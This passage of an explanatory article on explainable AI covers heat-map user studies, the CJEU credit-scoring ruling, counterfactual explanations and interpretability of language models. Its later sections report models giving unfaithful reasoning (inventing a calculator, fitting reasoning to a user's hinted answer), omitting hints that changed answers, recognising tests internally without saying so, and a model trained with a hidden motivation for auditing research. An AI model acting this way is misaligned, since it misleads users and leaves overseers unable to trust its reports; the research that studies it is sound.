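Accuracy may still matter, because the six methods also differ in how blurry, detailed or cluttered their maps are, and any of these differences could have hidden the benefit of a more faithful map. The removal test is imperfect too, because a photograph with missing pixels is unlike anything in the network's training data. Baer and colleagues avoided both problems by changing only the position of the highlighting, and they did find an effect. The two studies are compatible if large errors make a map useless but small differences in a faithfulness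 score matter less than how easy the map is to read.

Colin and colleagues think the maps failed with the foxes because they show which parts of the image the network used but not what it detected there. If a map highlights the ears of both species, a person still doesn't know whether the network was responding to their shape, size or colour. Consistent with this, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. A more faithful map would not fix this, because it would highlight the same ears more precisely. Baer and colleagues' participants also had to work out for themselves what the model had detected in the highlighted region, and many failed even though it was only a peak or a valley.

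Other experiments have also had mixed results. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used heat maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues found in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) that heat maps helped people notice some features a network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its answers to new images.

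*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of how heat maps affect people's performance. Of the 47 that compared heat maps with no explanation, 26 found a benefit, 33 no effect and 14 harm, with many counted more than once because their results differed across conditions or measures. The evidence that heat maps help was most consistent for finding biases, such as a network's reliance on backgrounds. Heat maps consistently failed to help people understand why a network misclassified images. Automated scores of heat map quality typically did not match the results from people.

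### A field that seldom tests its explanations on people

Most research on explanations still relies on such scores. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database search. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in their titles or abstracts, and 128 of these, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation on people.

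The true share is probably higher, because the search terms did not include the common phrase "user study" and many papers report such a study only in the main text. Suh and colleagues also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had tested their explanations with users. Even at that rate, most papers have no evidence that their explanations helped anyone.

Some of the existing tests are weak. Suh and colleagues found studies with only two or three experts, and others that simply asked people whether they thought a method was explainable. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, more than a third of the people with the least accurate maps would have said they understood the AI.

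Automated scores can still help reject explanations that badly misrepresent a model, since Baer and colleagues' participants learned almost nothing from maps with large errors. Developers can also use scores to check thousands of maps. But a developer who improves a method's faithfulness score from 0.85 to 0.90 has no good reason to claim that people will understand the model better. Supporting that claim requires testing the method with the intended users on a task like theirs, because the same heat-map method can help someone discover that a network relies on snow but not help them understand how a network distinguishes two species of fox. Such a test can be inexpensive for simple tasks. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one more method on one of their tasks would cost about $50.

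## A court ruling on credit scoring: what a refused customer must be told

Some companies have a legal duty to give customers an explanation they can understand. The leading European case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her as unlikely to pay. She asked why, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

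### A refused phone contract

Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, ran the credit check on the woman, who is called CK in the court papers. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Dun & Bradstreet appealed, arguing that because of its trade secrets it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

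The firm had told CK a score and said that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this didn't tell her enough to understand where the score came from. That decision became final, but the firm told her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, thought the firm had done enough, so CK took the city to court.

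The little information CK received may also have been wrong. She was told that her credit standing was very good, but the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said the firm should disclose at least the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check this information. The court then asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires.

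### What the CJEU decided

The case depended on the GDPR's rules for decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Dun & Bradstreet only supplied a score, and the phone company refused the customer. The CJEU had already addressed this situation in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that credit scoring counts as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to make a contract.

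On 27 February 2025 the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and what it concluded about them. The judges reasoned that people can't properly exercise their GDPR right to contest such decisions without understanding the reasons for them. The company must therefore explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, concisely and in plain language, so that they can understand which data it used. It can't avoid this duty by saying the calculation is too complex.

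The words "actually applied" mean the explanation must be faithful as well as understandable. If the Vienna court confirms that the real assessment differed from the one CK was shown, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference.

The CJEU said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough, even if it were perfectly faithful to the model. The expert's list would therefore not satisfy the GDPR by itself, although it would help another expert check the score. The word "complex" seems to leave room for disclosing the formula of a very simple model. A formula with two terms and a sentence about each might be the clearest explanation a customer could get.

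The judges also said the Vienna court could find an explanation sufficient if it told CK how much different personal data would have changed the result. They did not say that such an explanation would be enough in every case.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied customers access whenever access would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

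This procedure could also help expose false explanations, because a judge who has the formula can compare it with what the company told the customer. But the CJEU describes the judge's task as balancing the two sides' interests, and few people will go to court over a €10 contract. The ruling did not end CK's case, because the CJEU only interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

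### Finding the nearest input that passes

A counterfactual explanation describes how different data would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving one to everyone affected by an automated decision. They believed that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The CJEU has since ruled that it does, but the court's suggestion for CK closely resembles their proposal.

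In their definition, any feature that the explanation doesn't mention keeps its value, and ideally the others change as little as possible.

Suppose a lender uses this formula, with a pass mark of 12:

score = 0.5 × income in thousands of pounds - 2 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of £26,000 and two missed payments scores 13 - 4 = 9, so the lender refuses the application. The table shows how some changes would have affected the result.

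| Change | New score | Result | Total change | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of £32,000 | 12 | Pass | 6 | 0.75 |
| No missed payments | 13 | Pass | 2 | 2 |
| One missed payment | 11 | Refuse | 1 | 1 |
| Income of £28,000 and one missed payment | 12 | Pass | 3 | 1.25 |

The nearest passing change depends on how the program measures distance. The fourth column adds thousands of pounds to numbers of payments, which makes "no missed payments" the nearest. But the choice of units is arbitrary, and in single pounds the change in income would count as 6,000 instead of 6.

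Wachter and colleagues therefore divide each change by how much that feature typically varies:

d(x, x') = sum over features k of |xk - x'k| / MADk

Here x is the applicant's data and x' is the altered version. The median absolute deviation (MAD) for income is the median distance between each person's income and the median income. The last column of the table assumes a MAD of £8,000 for income and 1 for missed payments. An extra £6,000 is then a small change, because incomes vary so much, and the higher income becomes the nearest way to pass. Adding up absolute changes also tends to favour answers that alter only a few features, which are easier to explain.

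To find the nearest input that passes, a program searches for the x' that minimises

λ × (f(x') - y')² + d(x, x')

where f is the model and y' is the output the applicant wants. The first term penalises missing that output, and the second penalises moving far from the applicant's real data. The program finds the best x', increases λ, and searches again until the output is close enough. If λ is 1 in the loan example, the best answer is an income of £31,750, which scores 11.875 and just fails. If λ is 10, it is £31,975, which scores 11.9875. Higher values bring the answer as close to £32,000 as anyone needs. (The formula aims for a score of exactly 12, so a lender would need to adjust it to treat higher scores as equally good.)

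The search resembles training in reverse, because it keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the data. The same software can do both, even for large neural networks. Starting the search from different random points can produce several counterfactuals.

### What can go wrong in the search

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. Even this network had 941 weights, too many to describe to a student. They asked what would have to be different about a student for the network to predict an average grade.

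One Black student had an earlier grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28.0. The program at first used a distance measure that ignored the features' different scales, and it set race to -0.3, although the data allowed only 0 for white and 1 for Black. When the researchers restricted race to 0 or 1, the result was that the student would have needed to be white, with an exam score of 28.9 and a grade average of 5.3, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale. After they rescaled the features, the result was a white student with a grade average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4.

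The second answer is at least possible, and it shows that the network treated students differently by race. But a student can't use it to get a better prediction.

The same kind of search can fail more badly on images. It can find a change to a photograph that is too slight for anyone to notice but makes a network give it a completely different label. Such changes, called adversarial perturbations, meet the mathematical definition of a counterfactual but explain almost nothing to a person, partly because the altered image is unlike any real photograph. Wachter and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals are not yet reliable explanations for such data. Counterfactuals work much better on tables of meaningful features, like a lender's.

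### Several true explanations for one refusal

The invented applicant could truthfully be told that a higher income would have been enough, or a clean payment record, or a smaller improvement in both. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, because the nearest one may not be the most useful. They suggest that explanations could help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. The best counterfactual depends on which of these the applicant wants.

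An applicant who plans to apply again can try to earn more but can't undo a missed payment. The missed payments may matter more, however, to an applicant who wants to contest the decision. If the lender's records are wrong and the applicant never missed a payment, correcting them would raise the score to 13. If only one of the two entries is wrong, correcting it would raise the score to 11, and the lender would still refuse. An applicant who hears only about income has no reason to check the payment records.

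Even several counterfactuals don't reveal the whole model. An applicant who learned only the first three results in the table couldn't tell the lender's formula from a rule that approves anyone who earns at least £32,000 or has no missed payments, because both fit those results. But that rule would approve someone with an income of £40,000 and five missed payments, whom the lender would refuse because its formula gives them a score of 10.

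The gap could also hide discrimination. Suppose the lender adds 3 points for everyone who lives north of the river, and the applicant lives south of it. Every number in the table would stay the same, but a neighbour north of the river with the same income and payment record would score 12 and get the loan. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race had no effect on the decision, although one that changes race does show an effect.

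A counterfactual doesn't guarantee future approval either. If the applicant's income rises to £32,000 next year, the lender may have raised its pass mark or retrained its model by then. Changing jobs to earn more might also affect something else the lender measures.

A refusal letter with only one sentence about income would probably not satisfy the CJEU, because it leaves out some of the data the lender used. A better letter would say that the lender considered income and missed payments, give the values it had on record, and explain that higher income raises the score and missed payments lower it. It could then list two or three changes that would have led to approval. SHAP values would be a weaker choice, since customers may mistake them for the effect of changing an input.

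### A second European right, partly postponed

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act created another right to an explanation. People can ask for one if an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation then has to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the "main elements of the decision taken".

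Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Before the AI Act was adopted, an article from AlgoSoc, a research programme, asked what the new right would add if the GDPR already contained one. Article 86 most likely adds coverage of decisions in which a person plays a real part. If a loan officer weighs a credit score against an interview and other documents, the decision may not count as solely automated under the GDPR, but Article 86 could still cover it.

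BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the reasoning in CK's case also applies to Article 86, since both concern "meaningful" explanations. BEUC asks the EU for guidelines on how companies should interpret the article. It also wants companies to explain decisions without being asked, and to give reasons if they refuse to explain. It hopes that explanations will help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. A letter about one refusal is unlikely to reveal that much, and Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistical analysis is the best way to find systematic bias.

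As of December 2026, it is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86. The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed many of these rules to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected.

Article 86 was not postponed. It belongs to a different chapter of the AI Act, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date is still 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk were postponed. A customer could argue that the right already exists, and a lender could reply that no credit model legally counts as high-risk before December 2027.

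Under the AI Omnibus, the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a private lender that keeps its present model unchanged might never have to give an Article 86 explanation for it. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. The AI Omnibus does not amend the GDPR, so CK's right under that law is unaffected.

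### The American rule

US law has required lenders to give reasons since long before the current generation of AI. The main rule, Regulation B, implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. As quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, it requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score, or did not meet the lender's internal standards, is not enough.

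Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* gives two purposes for the rule. It discourages lenders from discriminating, because they know they must explain their decisions, and it tells refused applicants where they fell short, for instance that they had changed jobs too recently.

Regulation B is broader than the GDPR right in that it applies whether a person or a program made the decision, but it requires less detail. The invented lender could name "income" and "missed payments" as its principal reasons without telling the applicant that another £6,000 would have been enough.

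In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rule, published a circular on complex algorithms. According to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, lenders had to give specific reasons even if their model was too opaque for them to identify the reasons themselves. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with many others, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*.

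The agency withdrew its interpretation, but the regulation remains. CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a copy of the federal rules checked on 24 August 2026, still includes sample refusal notices and a form for notifying applicants that they can request specific reasons. The text of Regulation B also makes no exception for complicated models, so a lender that can't identify its principal reasons would still have difficulty complying.

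### Whether the law should favour readable models

None of these laws distinguishes between ante-hoc and post-hoc explanations, though there is a good argument for doing so when a decision can seriously harm someone. If the lender uses the two-term formula, an inspector can work out the correct explanation for any applicant and see at once whether a letter is wrong. If it uses a black box and SHAP, the inspector has to know how the program filled in missing features, and a dishonest lender can manipulate the results, as Slack and colleagues showed. Customers can't tell which kind of explanation they received, because the two letters may look the same. A legislator could require readable models for high-risk decisions, or make companies disclose how they produced each explanation.

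The main objection is that a readable model doesn't guarantee reasons people can understand. The CJEU held that a complex formula isn't an adequate explanation, even though it would be completely faithful. A lender with a 512-leaf tree still has to turn it into a short letter, while a lender with a black-box model can rerun a refused application with a higher income and truthfully report the result. Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025), a legal commentary, raises the question of what the ruling means for black-box models. The judgment doesn't prohibit them, but a lender that uses one must still describe the principles it actually applied, and a few counterfactuals may not be enough.

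The objection is convincing for the customer's letter but not for the inspector's work. The inspector needs to find details like the 3 points for living north of the river, which a letter can leave out even if everything in it is true. A readable model would make such details much easier to find. With a black box, the inspector would first have to suspect that address mattered, and then test many applications that differ only in address.

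It matters most that somebody has checked the letter's explanation against the model. A ban on all post-hoc explanations would be too broad, because it would cover the rerun application as well as the SHAP estimate. Lenders using a black box could then no longer tell customers exactly how much more income would have got them the loan, which is close to the kind of answer the CJEU suggested for CK.

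## Language models: the reasons a model gives and the steps it took

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95 (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). When they asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The researchers also traced the calculation inside the model and found a different method. One path estimated the sum at about 92. Another determined that the last digit was 5, because numbers ending in 6 and 9 always add up to a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

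The tracing lets a researcher follow the model's workings, and the reply rationalises its output, which are the two halves of the definition of explainability. The reply gives good reasons for believing that 36 + 59 = 95, and a pupil could use it to check the sum. But it doesn't correctly explain why the model produced 95, and it could mislead someone trying to predict which sums the model will get wrong. It would also not meet the CJEU's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied".

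Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests a reason for the mismatch. The model may have learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it had to develop its own method of adding. Nothing in this training would force its explanation to match its method.

### How the tracing works

Researchers can't read a model's calculation from its individual neurons, since each one usually has many unrelated functions. This is probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by training a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the first.

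A language model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one word to another, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information held at each word. The substitute network, called a cross-layer transcoder, replaces only the MLP layers. Researchers call its building blocks features, but they are patterns inside the network, unlike a lender's features, which are inputs. "Units" is a clearer name for them here. Training minimises

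reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active units

The first term makes the substitute reproduce the original layers' output. The second keeps most units inactive, so a reader has fewer to consider. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million units, with roughly a hundred active at any one word.

Researchers work out what a unit represents by reading passages of text that activate it. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could be more thorough by giving the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting which ones activated each unit.

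For each prompt, the program adds back whatever the substitute got wrong, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and copies the original model's attention patterns. These steps guarantee that the corrected version's output exactly matches the original's, so the match is not evidence that the two work the same way.

The program next draws an attribution graph, in which arrows show how strongly each unit drives others:

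strength of arrow = activation of the source unit × weight of the connection

Suppose the unit for "6 plus 9" has an activation of 2, and its connection to the unit for "the sum ends in 5" has a weight of 0.5. It then contributes 1 to that unit. The arrows into a unit add up to its total input, just as the terms in Sokol's formula add up to the prediction. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the program removes units and arrows with little influence on the output. Researchers then group similar units by hand. For 36 + 59, the simplified graph looks roughly like this:

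| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | Near 36, near 60 | Ends in 6, ends in 9 |
| Combine them | Near 36 plus near 60 | 6 plus 9 |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The full graph has another path of intermediate precision. The "6 plus 9" unit works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and the model uses it for more than written sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it active when the model had to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. The year was 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded.

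### Testing the graph on the original model

The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change the activity of a group of units in the original and check whether the rest of the calculation changes as the graph predicts. They choose their labels and groups before seeing the results.

When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of the units for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as the graph would suggest if the model kept the rough size and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. The match is partly luck, since reversing "ends in 9" gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6. Suppressing the units for rough size did not affect the last-digit path, which is better evidence that the paths are separate. In the journal citation, replacing "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

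The same method can reveal a step the model never writes down. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have memorised this answer, but the graph showed an intermediate step for Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas units with units for California, the model answered Sacramento.

In a medical example, the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right of her abdomen. The model had to name one more symptom to ask about, and it answered visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but units for preeclampsia were active and led to the answer. When the researchers suppressed them, the answer changed to loss of appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem. A doctor could use such an explanation to see which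 diagnosis led to a question. This was a textbook case, however. In a harder one, about a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model was really comparing diagnoses.

### What the tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these show only a small part of what the model did.

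Without its corrections, the substitute is a rough copy. Ameisen and colleagues tested substitutes for a small 18-layer model on prompts where the model was right but not very confident. The best substitute chose the same next word, or piece of a word, as the original model half the time. Across pairs of units, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second unit of switching off the first. But when the researchers made the same change to the corrected substitute and to the original model, the results diverged increasingly over successive layers.

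The method fails on some prompts because the important step happens in the attention layers, which the graph takes as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because units marking the correct answer were active at that option, but it didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

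In another case, the researchers disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled capital letters, and the model refused it. They could not trace what had triggered the refusal because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

The graphs are also hard to read. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words. A language model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers a difficult question, which is far too many to trace by hand.

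### Newer ways to look inside

Some of this work addresses the gaps. Anthropic's interpretability research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, lists a July 2025 method for explaining attention patterns and adding them to the graphs. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the approach to a model that handles both images and text, but human experts still derive the final circuit from each graph.

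In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that replaces the graph with prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two modified copies of the model. The first takes an activation, the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one word, and turns it into a text description. The second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction, since a description with the right information should make the numbers easier to recover. The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

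An accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is true as a reader would understand it, because the text could in principle be a private code between the two copies. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained the copies on ordinary summaries, then penalised the first copy for moving too far from its starting point.

They also tested whether the descriptions identified something that affected the output. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line included a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made matching edits, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They then used the second copy to convert both descriptions into activations and added the difference to the model's internal state. With a strong enough change, "mouse" and "house" became the most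 common endings, although the intervention worked only about half the time.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether the method helps find faults. The company had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden motivation, which led to odd habits such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Automated auditors had to identify the motivation without seeing the training data. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the method's descriptions, and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

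The descriptions sometimes include invented details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that never appeared in the text. A reader can catch these mistakes by checking the original passage, but cannot check claims about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other means. The method also takes a lot of computation because it generates hundreds of words or word pieces for every activation it describes.

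A July 2026 study, announced in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), looked for the parts of a model's internal state that it is ready to put into words. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the study's tool, the Jacobian lens, measures an activation's average effect, across many contexts, on what the model eventually writes. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, describes the result as a reportable subset of states in the model's middle layers. If most of the computation lies outside that subset, a model's account of its own steps will omit most of those steps, even if everything in the account is true.

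### Reasons written before and after the answer

Most people will never see an attribution graph and will instead read the model's self-explanation, which may come before or after its answer. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer is called chain-of-thought. A justification, like the reply about carrying the 1, comes after it. Researchers often call a justification a "post-hoc explanation", where "post-hoc" means after the answer rather than after training.

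A language model predicts what comes next from all the text so far, so reasoning written before an answer (chain-of-thought) can help produce that answer. A justification written afterwards can't have affected the answer, though it might still describe the cause correctly. Chain-of-thought is more likely to be faithful, but its steps may play no part in the answer, or may be written to fit an answer the model had already reached.

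Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples of chain-of-thought in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

- In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64. Its written reasoning used the square root of 64, and the graph showed that it had really computed this. The reasoning was faithful.
- In the second, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. It seems to have guessed.
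- In the third, the model needed the same cosine and then had to multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine.

The third example is the most worrying for a user who wants a second opinion, because the model's reasoning seemed to confirm the user's answer but had come from it. The graph didn't show why the model used the hint, since that depended on attention.

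The researchers confirmed the difference by varying the answer the user suggested, a test that requires no access to the model's internals. On the cosine problem, the model's reasoning always arrived at the new suggestion, whereas on the square root problem it always found that the square root of 64 was 8. A user who suspects that a hint has influenced an answer can also change or remove the hint and ask again.

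These examples took a lot of work, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) tries to search more systematically for written reasoning that doesn't match the model's internal computation. It traces selected words in the reasoning and builds a compact graph for each sentence.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

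Researchers can also vary a hint to measure how often written reasoning omits something important. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain-of-thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Both models were trained to reason at length before answering, so their reasoning looked thorough even when it left out what had changed the answer.

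Anthropic studied newer models by producing text descriptions of their activations and checking these for signs that a model had identified a situation as a test. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test may behave differently with real users. In one test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files, the descriptions showed such signs 16% of the time, though Claude never wrote that it thought it was being tested. The signs appeared on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and in less than 1% of real conversations.

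These figures are less certain than those for hints, because researchers can change a hint and see directly whether it affected the answer, but nobody can check independently whether a model had "identified" a test. The signs did become less common when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the tests to be more realistic, as they should if the measure is accurate. The figures also don't measure how often these internal signs changed what Claude did. Even so, someone monitoring only the written reasoning would have missed all the signs in the coding test.

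### Whether an unfaithful explanation can still help

A person may learn something useful from a self-explanation even if it leaves out steps. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates an explanation's utility, or whether it helps people reach their goals, from its faithfulness and plausibility. One such goal is to predict what the model will answer next.

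Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with a variant of forward simulation. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3, all old models by late 2026, answered yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" The models also gave both kinds of self-explanation. Hong and Roth then altered each question and asked people or AI judges (language models standing in for people) to predict the model's new answer. As in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the predictor saw the model's original answer in both phases but its explanation only in the second.

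The researchers altered the questions in seven ways. The three models each wrote one set of new questions. The other four sets followed fixed recipes:

- One recipe replaced a key term, so "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car.
- One changed a quantity, as in "Do all birds fly?" and "Do some birds fly?"
- One added facts, for instance that the animal in a question about pets is a large wild tiger.
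- One reversed an assumption, for instance by supposing that France had a president instead of a king.

For the human test, the researchers told 28 volunteers to predict what GPT-4 would answer, even if they thought the answer was wrong.

| Change to the question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
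| Quantity changed | 82% | 84% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Each row covers 100 questions, so with the explanations, people made about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. A gain that small could be due to chance. The volunteers also saw each question again in the second phase, and no comparison group saw the questions again without explanations. When an assumption was reversed, people did worse than a coin flip in both phases.

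The explanations improved people's predictions only slightly but raised their average confidence much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. That is risky for anyone relying on a model, and it fits the earlier results with charts and heat maps, where people often felt they understood a model that they couldn't predict.

The volunteers' comments suggest that a self-explanation helps when it states a rule that also applies to the new question. One explanation mentioned a US programme that gives free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and a volunteer used this to predict the answer to a question about guaranteed school lunches. Explanations were less useful when the new question changed a condition they hadn't covered. Some explanations misled volunteers. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer assumed from this that the model would call police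 work dangerous. Hong and Roth present this as a case in which a persuasive detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

### AI judges as stand-ins for people

The AI judges gained far more from the explanations than the volunteers did. The table shows the average increase in the share of correct predictions, where 0.10 means 10 more correct predictions per hundred.

| Judge | With chain-of-thought | With a justification |
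|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.302 | 0.315 |
| Stronger | 0.149 | 0.156 |

Justifications helped the judges slightly more than chain-of-thought did, even though chain-of-thought was longer. The stronger judge gained less, probably because it already predicted well without help. On questions with added facts, for example, it was right 62.7% of the time before seeing any explanation, compared with 40.5% for the weaker judge.

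A score of 40.5% on yes-or-no questions is worse than guessing, probably because a judge could decline to answer if it lacked information, while volunteers always had to answer. Part of the judges' gain may therefore come from attempting more questions once they had an explanation, which makes it hard to compare with the volunteers' gain of two percentage points.

The judge was also a poor substitute for the volunteers on individual questions. It matched their predictions about 60% of the time in the first phase and 59% in the second, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. A developer who tested an explanation only on AI judges could greatly overestimate how much it would help people.

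Judges are cheap and fast, and researchers have begun to use them on a large scale. But in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that judges may score well without depending much on the explanations. They studied text classifiers that did tasks such as guessing a person's occupation from a biography or deciding whether a film review was positive. The judge saw explanations of how a classifier worked and then predicted its labels for new texts. These explanations were concepts, feature attributions from methods such as LIME, or written reasons.

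They chose the new texts so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on half. A judge that always gave the true label would therefore score 50%. On several datasets, though, judges scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the names of the classes. Even a judge that matched all the classifier's correct labels would have to match 40% of its mistakes to reach 70%. The judges had seen no examples of those mistakes, so the same texts presumably misled them too.

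Adding explanations made little difference to most of the judges' predictions. In one task, the classifier had to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons. One explanation linked dentists with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth". Another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as concepts that counted against the label. The two methods led to the same average score, 71.2%, although the first explanation seems much more informative. Explanations helped more when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Telling a judge to simulate the classifier generally lowered its score.

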